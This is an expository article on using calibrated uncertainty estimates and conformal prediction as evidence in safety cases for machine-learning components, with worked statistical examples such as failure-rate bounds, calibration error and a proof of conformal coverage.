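# Conformal prediction and calibrated uncertainty estimates as evidence in safety arguments

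## What a safety argument needs from an uncertainty estimate

Several methods attach an uncertainty estimate to each of a machine-learning model's predictions, in the form of a number or a set that expresses how far off the prediction may be. Ensemble methods train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. Bayesian approximations estimate a probability distribution over one model's parameters. Recalibration uses labelled data to correct a model's predicted probabilities. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and, given an assumption about the data, guarantees how often such sets contain the true answer.

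Developers of cars, medical devices and other systems that can injure people would like to use uncertainty estimates as evidence of safety. Most of the difficulty is in showing how an estimate about predictions supports a safety claim, which is about harm.

### Safety cases and assurance deficits

In aerospace, rail and nuclear power, developers set out the argument for a system's safety in a safety case. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for current AI systems and divides the case into claims, argument and evidence. A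 claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning linking the evidence to the claim.

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses an automated emergency brake as its running example. A learned perception component locates the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around the vehicle, and a decision module overrides the driver when a collision looks imminent. The top claim is that the brake prevents accidents in stated situations without causing new ones. This claim rests on another about perception, for instance that the component misses a pedestrian in at most one encounter in 1,000. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) points out that "detect a pedestrian" is too loose a requirement, because developers have to specify the distance, how much of the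 person may be hidden, and how many consecutive errors the car can tolerate. If the evidence is a test on labelled recordings, the argument also has to explain why the result should hold in future traffic, for example next winter.

Hawkins and colleagues define an assurance deficit as any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence in a claim. They propose accompanying the safety argument with a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons for believing each step, shows that the developers have looked for gaps, and explains why the remaining ones are tolerable. Probably the most useful part of the idea is that a deficit marks a place where counter-evidence may exist. If a team has never checked its uncertainty estimates on night scenes, a reviewer can ask how likely such a check would be to show that the estimates are unreliable there.

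If the test recordings contain no snow, the four remedies that Hawkins and colleagues list would roughly be to add a radar, switch the function off in snow, find an independent source of evidence, or collect recordings in snow. University of York's *Managing assurance deficits* also allows a developer to accept the risk, and notes that operating restrictions can be loosened as experience accumulates. All these options depend on someone writing down that snow is missing. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, and a reassuring uncertainty score can easily encourage that bias.

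### A signal in operation, or evidence before release

An uncertainty estimate can serve as a signal during operation. When it crosses a threshold, the car slows down, or the system withholds the prediction and passes the case to a person. Burton counts an erroneous output as a safety-related failure only if later processing does not sufficiently compensate for it, so a good signal can lower the system's failure rate without making the model more accurate. For example, if the detector missed a pedestrian in 1% of encounters and the signal fired in nine out of ten of those, misses without a signal would occur in 0.1% of encounters. The argument would then need evidence that the signal fires in nine out of ten misses, evidence that slowing down is safe and happens in time, and some idea of how often the car slows down unnecessarily.

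The estimate can also be part of the evidence, gathered before release, that failures are rare. The important property here is calibration, which means that a stated probability matches the observed frequency among the cases that receive it. In Burton's example, about 80% of the objects that a model detects with a score of 0.8 should be correct detections. If a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, its error rate over a population equals the average of one minus the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Such scores could therefore support a claim about the failure rate even where labels are scarce. However, a pedestrian that a detector misses has no score, so calibration among detected objects does not account for the missed ones, which matter most for an emergency brake.

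An uncertainty estimate can be good for predicting the failure rate but poor as an alarm for individual errors, or the reverse. A model that gave 0.9 confidence for every input, and was right on 90% of them, would be perfectly calibrated but useless as an alarm. Scores that are all too high would understate the failure rate, but may still rank the wrong answers below the right ones. They would then make a decent alarm once developers had set the threshold on labelled data.

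In both roles, the safety case needs evidence about the estimator itself. A neural-network classifier, for example, gives each possible answer a softmax score between 0 and 1. Burton and Herd (2023) point out in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* that these scores need not match the actual probability of being correct, because the conditions that learning theory assumes (independent samples, the same distribution in training and use, enough data) often fail in practice. A score of 0.99 comes from the same model whose reliability is in question, so only a comparison with known answers can show how often answers with that score are correct.

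The literature uses "confidence" for three largely unrelated things: a model's score (such as 0.95), the confidence level of a statistical bound (such as 95%), and a reviewer's justified belief in a claim.

### The statistical terms

A prediction set is a set of possible answers that a method gives in place of a single prediction. A classifier might give "pedestrian or cyclist", and a distance estimator might give an interval such as 18 to 23 metres. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer. It is a property of the method over a population of cases, since any particular set either contains the true answer or does not. A method can always achieve high coverage by listing every possible answer, so a user must also check the size of the sets.

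Developers use a calibration set, which is labelled data kept out of training, to set the threshold that decides which answers enter a prediction set or to correct a model's probabilities. The results carry over to new cases only if those cases and the calibration data meet a condition, usually exchangeability, which means that their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. If someone shuffled 1,000 calibration images together with one new image from the road, exchangeability would make each of the 1,001 equally likely to be the new one, whatever the images showed. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive frames of a video generally are not, because each frame resembles its neighbours.

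Distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of the calibration data and the data met in use. It can change a failure rate greatly even when the model stays the same. Suppose a detector fails in 0.05% of daytime encounters and 1% of night-time ones. On a test set with 5% night scenes, its expected failure rate is just under 0.1%. For a fleet with 30% of its encounters at night, the rate is about 0.34%. Burton's acceptance condition accounts for this by weighting every input by its probability in operation, but he concedes that nobody can fully characterise that distribution for a system such as an automated car. A measured failure rate is therefore always an approximation of the rate in use.

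### Context, evidence and inference

Hawkins and colleagues (2011) distinguish three kinds of assertion in a safety argument, and Burton and Herd use the distinction to look for weak points in arguments about machine learning. Asserted context is the claim that the stated conditions, definitions and assumptions are the right ones. Asserted evidence is the claim that an item of evidence is sound and supports what it is meant to. The 2011 paper and the body of Burton and Herd's paper call this "asserted solution". Asserted inference is the claim that the sub-claims, if true, are enough to establish the conclusion above them.

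A safety argument that uses an uncertainty estimate needs to establish whether the calibration data came from the application scope, meaning the conditions of use for which developers specified and tested the component. It also needs to establish whether the model in the vehicle is the one the team tested or a version shrunk afterwards to fit cheaper hardware, and who decided what the correct answers were. Correct answers can be hard to define. Burton and Herd note that developers of a pedestrian detector have an incomplete understanding of what constitutes a pedestrian, and one of their suggested remedies is to simplify the requirement and detect all obstacles, human or not.

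A statistician would ask how many cases the evidence covers, how many of them were rare and difficult, whether the report gives a bound or only a point estimate, and whether anyone tuned the threshold on the data later used to test it. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues (2020), in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, guard against tuning on test data with a separate verification set. An assurance team assembles this set, looks for rare edge cases, and withholds it from the developers until the model is final. Some evidence remains weak whatever the procedure, such as measurements of how well a detector catches out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. Burton and Herd recommend synthetic test data for these detectors, but the measurements are still limited evidence because such inputs are rare and hard to define.

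The inference from the estimate to safety is the easiest step to overlook, because the statistics can be correct without measuring the hazard. Suppose prediction sets have 95% coverage over all road users. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the cases, coverage for them could be 70% while the overall figure stayed at 95%. Average coverage also weights all errors equally, so confusing a van with a lorry counts as much as confusing a child with a shadow. Even a correct warning does not reduce risk if the planning software doesn't use it. Burton and Herd raise a related doubt about out-of-distribution detection, because developers may not know how much such inputs contribute to the overall failure rate. If they contribute little, a monitor could detect them all and still prevent few accidents.

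Several lines of evidence for a claim can share the same gap, and Hawkins and colleagues advise developers to check for this. For example, if an accuracy test and a calibration check use the same recordings, and those recordings contain no snow, neither provides evidence about how the system performs in snow.

### How many tests bound a failure rate

Much of the evidence about an estimator or a component comes from counting failures in a test, and a safety argument needs a bound on the failure rate as well as the count. If a test produces no failures, the observed rate is zero, which is a poor guide to the future rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made this point to surgeons who claimed series of operations without complications.

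Suppose testers run n independent trials, each with the same failure probability p, and observe k failures. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is exactly 5%. At any higher failure rate, a result this good would be rarer still. With no failures, the chance of the result is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the bound solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

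The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −2.996, and statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 3,000 trials without a failure, the exact bound is 0.000998 and the rule gives 0.001. If the true failure rate were 0.001, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials would be about 5%. If the rate were 0.002, the chance would be about 0.25%.

One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.0016, and two raise it to about 0.0021. A stricter confidence level also raises it: at 99%, the bound is 0.0015 even with no failures in 3,000 trials. A quantitative safety target is the highest failure probability that a component may have, derived from the risk accepted for the whole system. Showing in this way that a failure rate is below a target of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, which is one reason developers look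 for arguments that combine several safeguards.

The 95% describes the procedure. Over repeated sampling, at least 95% of such bounds lie at or above the true rate. It is not the probability that this component's rate is below 0.001. Calculating that probability requires a prior distribution, which states what was believed about the rate before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for supplying one. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, although the old agent's known risk was 0.15%. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, there is a 95% probability that the new risk is below 0.11%. This is a fair criticism of the rule as a summary of what people know. In a safety case, though, the reviewer often doubts the developer's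 prior belief that the component is good, so a bound that doesn't depend on that belief is appealing.

Their other objection is harder to set aside. Whether an upper or a lower bound is the cautious choice depends on what the estimate is used to calculate. They met this problem when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after a screening programme had returned about 13,000 correct negatives. In Smith, Winkler and Fryback's *The First Positive* (2000), the upper bound on the false-positive rate, 3 in 13,000, leads to a probability of 1.7% that a positive result is genuine. Winkler and colleagues instead updated a prior of their own with the 13,000 negatives, which gave an average false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a probability of 5.3%. The upper bound had made the disorder seem about a third as likely. The same could happen with a runtime alarm.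 Anyone who uses an upper bound on its false-alarm rate to work out how seriously to take an alarm will take it less seriously than the evidence warrants.

The bound can also be wrong if the trials are flawed. Three thousand video frames are not 3,000 independent trials if they come from 100 encounters with pedestrians. If the frames within an encounter nearly always succeed or fail together, the effective sample is closer to 100, and the bound is about 0.03 instead of 0.001. The calculation also doesn't allow for wrong labels, or for a test set with too few night scenes. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in templates for safety cases of autonomous systems, separate the doubt that a statistical technique expresses, which is all that the 95% here covers, from doubt about whether the technique's assumptions hold. They regard the calculus for combining the two as a research topic,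 and expect that in many situations people will have to judge the second kind qualitatively.

### Questions for every method

The same questions apply to an ensemble, a conformal predictor or a plain test campaign:

- What exactly does the method claim? It may be a calibrated probability, a coverage, or a bound on a failure rate, and the safety case has to connect that quantity to harm.
- About which population? An average over all inputs can hide a group or a condition in which the component does badly.
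- With what confidence? A figure measured on a finite sample needs a bound and a confidence level, and the number of independent cases behind it.
- Under which assumptions? Independence, exchangeability, correct labels and an unchanged model each need their own support, or an entry in the list of assurance deficits.

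## Ensembles, Bayesian approximations and measured calibration

Ordinary training leaves a neural network with a single set of weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. Many other sets of weights would fit the training data about as well but might predict differently on an unusual input. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation all average predictions over several sets of weights, which lowers the probability assigned to an answer when those predictions differ.

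Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, and averaging over weights is an attempt to measure some of it.

### Deep ensembles

The standard recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Developers train M networks (five by default) with the same architecture on the whole training set. The networks differ only in their random initial weights and in the order in which they process the data. Each one minimises a loss based on a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. The usual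 cross-entropy loss has this property. The ensemble's predictive probability is the plain average

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x).

If five networks give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.20, the ensemble's average is 0.70. Five networks that all gave 0.70 would produce the same average, so developers who want to use the disagreement as a warning have to record it separately.

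For numerical predictions, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the means. Suppose three networks estimate a distance at 18, 20 and 22 metres, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The combined estimate is 20 metres with a standard deviation of about 1.9 metres, most of which comes from the disagreement between the networks.

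### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero on each pass, which reduces overfitting. Developers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. They run the same input through the network T times, zeroing a new random set of units each time, and average the T outputs. The method needs no change to a network that already uses dropout, but it multiplies the computation for each prediction.

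Gal and Ghahramani give dropout a Bayesian justification. Combining a prior distribution over a network's weights with the training data gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of weights is given the data. They show that dropout training approximately fits a distribution over weights to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that defines a distribution over functions. Each random choice of units to drop then amounts to one draw from the fitted distribution.

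For numerical predictions, the variance is the variance among the T passes plus a constant 1/τ, where

τ = p l² / (2Nλ).

Here p is the probability of keeping a unit, N is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and l is a length-scale that describes how quickly the modeller expects the function to vary. With the other settings fixed, doubling l cuts the constant to a quarter without any new data.

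Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, predicting far beyond the training period. Ordinary dropout predicted an absurd value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout also predicted absurd values, but with a wide uncertainty band. The band's width depended on the network's activation function, and with a different one they had to plot eight standard deviations instead of two to make the band visible.

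### The Laplace approximation

*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) describes the Laplace approximation, which starts from an already trained network. The trained weights θ\* sit at a minimum of the loss, which corresponds to a peak of the posterior. The method approximates the loss around this minimum with a quadratic function, so the posterior becomes a Gaussian distribution centred on θ\*. Its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The variance is larger in directions where the loss is flatter, because a wider range of weights fits the data.

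To predict, developers can sample sets of weights from this Gaussian and average the outputs, as in the other two methods. They can also treat the network as linear near θ\*, which gives a Gaussian distribution over the network's raw output without sampling. For two classes, a standard formula turns the mean m and variance s² of the raw output into a probability by dividing m by √(1 + πs²/8) and applying the logistic function. A mean raw output of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 with no variance and 0.87 with a variance of 9.

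The number of entries in the full Hessian is the square of the number of weights, so practical versions simplify it. A common choice is to treat only the last layer as uncertain. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) writes this version as a point mass on all the earlier layers, so it assumes the features the network extracts are known. If those features do not distinguish a wheelchair user from a parked bicycle, sampling the last-layer weights will not reveal the problem.

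### What would make the probabilities correct

The ideal behind the Bayesian methods is an average over all possible weights,

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ,

where each θ counts in proportion to its posterior probability given the training data D. Suppose nature drew the true weights from the prior, and then generated the data from a network with those weights. Over many repetitions of this process, the exact average would give calibrated probabilities. A safety case, however, concerns one fixed world, and developers usually choose the prior for convenience. Daxberger and colleagues assume a Gaussian prior centred on zero because it corresponds to the usual penalty on large weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warn that such priors can lead to unreasonable uncertainties.

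The model class also has to contain a model that gives the true probabilities. If it doesn't, more data will usually concentrate the posterior on the least bad sets of weights, and the method will become confident in a wrong model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call doubt about the right type of model "model uncertainty" and separate it from doubt about which member of the chosen class is best. Averaging over weights within one class addresses only the second kind of doubt. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues expect ensembles to do better when the truth lies outside the class, because a combination of networks can represent more than any single network, but this expectation does not guarantee anything about error rates.

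Finally, the approximation has to be close to the exact posterior. The Laplace approximation describes the region around one peak, but a neural network's posterior has many. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object to treating dropout as a posterior approximation because a sensible approximation must depend on the training data, while users often fix the dropout rate in advance. They find it more plausible to regard Monte Carlo dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights. The members of a deep ensemble are not drawn from a posterior in the usual sense, and because they share their training data, they can all make the same mistake.

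None of these methods has a finite-sample guarantee, meaning a statement about errors that holds with a known probability for the amount of data available. Drawing more samples from the model doesn't provide one. For example, if the outputs of 100 dropout passes have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a standard error of 0.02. That standard error measures how precisely the passes estimate the average over dropout patterns, but this average may be far from the frequency of correct answers. A finite-sample guarantee would have to come from comparing the model's probabilities with known answers.

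### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The usual comparison is a reliability diagram. Testers sort labelled predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and plot the share of correct answers in each bin against its average confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal show overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

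ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, acc(b) is the share of correct answers and conf(b) is the average confidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) weights overconfidence and underconfidence equally, although only overconfidence makes a system look safer than it is. It also depends on the choice of bins, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel out. It doesn't measure how well a model distinguishes easy cases from hard ones, so a model that always states 0.9 confidence has an ECE of zero if it is right 90% of the time.

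### The Brier score and its decomposition

The Brier score does reward a method for separating easy cases from hard ones. If uᵢ is the stated probability that prediction i is wrong, and eᵢ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the score is the average of (uᵢ − eᵢ)², and lower is better. After grouping predictions with the same stated probability, it splits into

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability.

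The variance is ē(1 − ē), where ē is the overall error rate, so it depends only on the model's accuracy. The resolution is Σ_b (n_b/N)(ē_b − ē)², where ē_b is the error rate in group b. It measures how far the groups' error rates differ from the average. The unreliability is Σ_b (n_b/N)(u_b − ē_b)², the average squared gap between stated and observed error rates. The classifier that always states 0.9 has a score of 0.09, which is entirely variance.

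Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied this decomposition to traffic sign recognition in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. A car photographs a sign repeatedly as it approaches, and a majority vote over up to ten images lowered the error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%. The paper compares ways of combining the single-image error probabilities into one, and reports how much of the unreliability comes from overconfidence. Its own method uses a decision tree that considers image quality and how consistent the answers have been.

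| Way of combining the error probabilities | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 0.0490 | 0.00565 | 0.0056 |
| Take the largest | 0.0588 | 0.01002 | 0.0000005 |
| Take the smallest | 0.0481 | 0.00152 | 0.00018 |
| Decision tree | 0.0356 | 0.00101 | 0 |

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors on successive images are independent, but rain or a dirty lens affects every image, so the resulting miscalibration is almost all overconfidence. Taking the largest probability gives the worst Brier score and the worst unreliability, but almost no overconfidence. An engineer who chose between these two methods by Brier score would pick multiplication, which is probably the wrong choice for a braking system.

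### Temperature scaling

Developers can correct miscalibrated probabilities after training. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, names temperature scaling and isotonic regression as common techniques. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs z by a single positive number T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

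Developers choose the temperature T that minimises the average of −log p(correct answer) on held-out labelled data. For raw outputs of 4, 2 and 0, the first answer gets a probability of 0.87 at T = 1 and 0.67 at T = 2.

Temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy, because the answer with the highest probability stays the same for every T. With two classes, the order of the inputs by confidence also stays the same, so a wrong answer that ranked above a correct one still does. The method can reduce average overconfidence, but it does little to help confidence distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. A single T also cannot correct a model that is overconfident at night and underconfident by day. Because T was chosen to fit the held-out set, the corrected model needs to be tested on new data that resemble the conditions of use.

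### A confident bin with too many errors

Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions and assigns 99% confidence to 200 of them, of which 6 are wrong. The error rate in this bin is 3%, three times the stated 1%. The bin's contribution to the ECE is

(200/10,000) × |0.97 − 0.99| = 0.0004.

The bin adds even less to the unreliability term of the Brier score, 0.000008, because that term squares the gap. If all 200 predictions were wrong, the bin would still add only about 0.02 to the ECE. A team that accepted any model with an ECE below 0.03 could therefore accept a classifier whose most confident answers were always wrong.

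With 6 errors in these 200 predictions, and assuming independent cases, the binomial bound used for test campaigns gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 5.8% on the error rate. The team can therefore claim that at most 5.8% of predictions made with 99% confidence are wrong, but not that only 1% are. The data are evidence against a 1% error rate, since that rate would produce six or more errors in only about 1.6% of such samples. This evidence is weaker if someone picked this bin as the worst of ten, because the chance that at least one of ten independent, perfectly calibrated bins like this one would have six or more errors is about 15%.

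The bin was also too small to support the stated figure. Even with no errors, 200 predictions give an upper bound of 1.5% on the error rate, and a bound of 1% requires 299 error-free predictions.

The 6 confident errors are 0.06% of all 10,000 predictions, with an upper bound of 0.12%. This is a different claim from the error rate among confident predictions, and it looks much better mainly because the classifier is rarely so confident. If the system acted only on predictions with 99% confidence, it would pass 98% of its cases to the fallback.

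### Safety-oriented comparisons

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning with Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) bases its comparison on this trade-off. It calls a prediction certain if its confidence exceeds a threshold. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs on which the model is certain and wrong, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share on which it is certain and right. In the example above, these rates are 0.06% and 1.94%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield and colleagues, 2021) adopts both as rough measures of how safe and how effective a component is.

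Henne and colleagues compared plain softmax scores, Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes, ensembles of seven networks and two methods that train the network to output its own uncertainty. They tested these methods on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. Ensembles gave the best results on all three. On CIFAR-10, sending uncertain images to the fallback could cut the remaining error rate (the share of all images accepted but misclassified) from almost 12% to 2%, but the remaining accuracy rate (the share accepted and classified correctly) would fall to 75%. The fallback would handle the other 23% of images, more than half of which the network would have classified correctly.

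In these results, a poorly calibrated method could still be a useful alarm. Learned confidence, one of the self-reporting methods, was poorly calibrated on CIFAR-10 because it often gave low confidence to correct answers, yet it came second in the trade-off between error and accuracy. Plain softmax did surprisingly well on traffic signs with a six-layer network. With a deeper network on CIFAR-10, its scores were much worse calibrated and much less useful as an alarm. Monte Carlo dropout had a different problem in the deeper network, where its repeated passes hardly varied.

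The error rates in the study are point estimates. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, a remaining error rate of 0.1% is ten images, and the 95% upper bound is 0.17%. The study also evaluates every threshold on the same test set, so a developer who picks a threshold from its curves needs new data to measure the error rate at that threshold. In experiments, Herd and Burton (2024, *Can you trust your ML metrics?*) found that single point estimates of common metrics tend to overestimate performance.

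*DADEE* (2024) measured how uncertainty estimates affected the behaviour of a simulated robot that had to satisfy a safety constraint with a required probability. Without any uncertainty estimate, the robot's error rate was 24.2%. With a required probability of 0.9, which allows 10% errors, the rate was 3.7% with Monte Carlo dropout, 0.4% with a variant of ensembles and 0.3% with the paper's own method. Raising the required probability from 0.6 to 0.9 barely changed the error rate with dropout, so it was a poor guide to the actual probability of satisfying the constraint, although the robot made fewer errors than allowed.

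More recent work complicates the ranking of methods. netidee's *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detction* (2025), a project blog, reports that the simplest of four methods did best across six datasets and eight metrics. This is weak evidence, but it fits softmax's good results in 2020. *MetaErr* (2026) sorts test images from least to most uncertain and measures accuracy on those the system answers. On a dataset of house numbers, methods including softmax and Monte Carlo dropout did much better than a random order. These accuracies convert directly into Henne's rates. For example, 98% accuracy on the most certain 80% of cases would mean a remaining error rate of 1.6% (2% of 80%).

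Uncertainty methods are still hard to compare across studies. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) points out that researchers use different measures of uncertainty for different methods, for example variance for ensembles and mutual information for Bayesian models, and proposes a common metric. For numerical predictions, *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) attributes the limited use of uncertainty estimates in safety-critical applications partly to the difficulty of evaluating them. Where possible, a safety case should probably rely on tests of the method on its own task rather than on the method's general reputation.

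### Which claim the evidence supports

Curves of remaining error against remaining accuracy show how well a method ranks cases by risk. They can support a claim that having a person review the least certain tenth of cases would catch, say, half of the errors.

A reliability diagram, a low ECE or a low unreliability term supports the claim that stated probabilities match observed frequencies on average. This helps in estimating a failure rate over a population like the test set. It provides little evidence about a small group of cases, as the example of the 200 confident predictions shows, even if the system acts without a check in those cases.

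Safety requirements often concern that group. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of automated quality inspection in which fewer than 1 in 10,000 products may leave the plant with a defect. Supporting this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independently sampled products without a missed defect, at a threshold the developers fixed beforehand. The scoring method affects how many products human inspectors must check, but not how many test cases are needed.

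Groß and colleagues build an upper bound on the error rate into the uncertainty estimate itself. Their decision tree divides the images into groups of at least 200 calibration cases and gives each group a bound at 99.9% confidence. The lowest bound, 0.72%, applied to 65.9% of test cases. But the calibration images came from only 392 series of photographs, each repeated 28 times with alterations to simulate different weather and lighting. The images are therefore not independent cases, and the true confidence level is probably below 99.9%.

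## How conformal prediction obtains its coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction has a finite-sample coverage guarantee, which ensembles and Bayesian approximations lack. Like a reliability diagram, it compares a model's outputs with known answers, but it uses the comparison to decide which answers to include in a prediction set. The guarantee comes from a counting argument about the order of the data, so it doesn't require a prior or a good model.

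### Origins

*Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) attaches a confidence to each prediction of a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends on only a few of the training points, called support vectors. The method adds the new point to the training data twice, once with each label, and fits the classifier each time. With the correct label, the new point is no more likely to be a support vector than any other point. Suppose the machine classifies a handwritten digit as a 2, and labelling it 7 would make it one of the 5% of points that are support vectors. Then either the prediction is right or an event with a probability of about 5% has occurred, so the method gives the prediction 95% confidence.

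Gammerman and colleagues tested their procedure on 100 handwritten twos and sevens after training on 800. Choosing the label with the higher confidence gave five errors, while the ordinary support vector machine made one. They therefore kept the ordinary machine's predictions and used their procedure only to calculate the confidence. Later methods mostly keep this division between the model that predicts and the calculation that quantifies its uncertainty.

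*Transduction with Confidence and Credibility* (Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk, 1999) added a second number, "credibility", to indicate how reliable the data behind a prediction are. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the split version of conformal prediction, now the most common in practice, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer published the first book on the subject in 2005.

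### The split conformal algorithm

1. Train a model on part of the labelled data and keep n other cases as the calibration set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that says how badly the answer y fits the model's output for the input x. For a classifier, it can be one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
3. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration cases.
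4. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the share of misses that the user will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input x, include every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

The resulting sets have coverage of at least 1 − α. If k is larger than n, there is no k-th score, and the set has to include every possible answer. To avoid this, n must be at least 1/α − 1. Coverage of 90% requires at least 9 calibration cases, and 99.9% requires at least 999. A miss probability of one in a million would require 999,999 cases, so very strict targets require as much data here as in a plain test campaign.

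### Proof of the guarantee

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new input's true answer, which nobody knows yet. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. Suppose k ≤ n and no two scores are equal.

1. Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest of the other n scores exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n + 1.
2. The n + 1 cases are exchangeable, and the same function s converts each of them into a score, so the scores are exchangeable too. Sₙ₊₁ is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
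3. The probability that its rank is k or lower is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of how k was chosen.

Only step 2 of the proof uses exchangeability. Coverage is at least k/(n + 1) even when some scores are tied. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

The proof also shows why the formula for k contains n + 1. With 20 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the 18th smallest score covers 90% of the calibration cases, but a new case's score has only an 18/21 chance (about 86%) of falling at or below it. The formula selects the 19th smallest score, which raises that chance to 19/21, or just over 90%.

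The score function must not depend on the calibration cases. If the model had trained on them, it would probably fit them better than it fits new cases, and the threshold would be too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues formally require the calibration and new cases to be exchangeable given the training data. A random split of one exchangeable dataset satisfies this condition.

None of the steps depends on the model's accuracy, so the guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is. It would hold for an untrained network, or for one whose supplier reveals nothing about how it works. However, the guaranteed coverage is an average over inputs and over possible draws of the calibration set.

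### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has four possible answers, and the score is one minus the probability of the answer. There are 19 calibration images, and α is 0.1, so k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. The invented scores, in order, are

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.41, 0.52, 0.64, **0.78**, 0.93.

The 18th score is 0.78, so a prediction set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.22. The table shows this threshold applied to a clear image and one taken in poor light.

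| Answer | Easy image: probability | Score | Hard image: probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Cyclist | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Car | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| None of these | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The set for the easy image is {pedestrian}, and the set for the hard one is {pedestrian, cyclist}. A more accurate model might have a threshold of 0.30. If it gave the same probabilities for the hard image, the set would be empty, because no answer has a probability of at least 0.70. An empty set always misses the true answer, but the system can detect that the set is empty.

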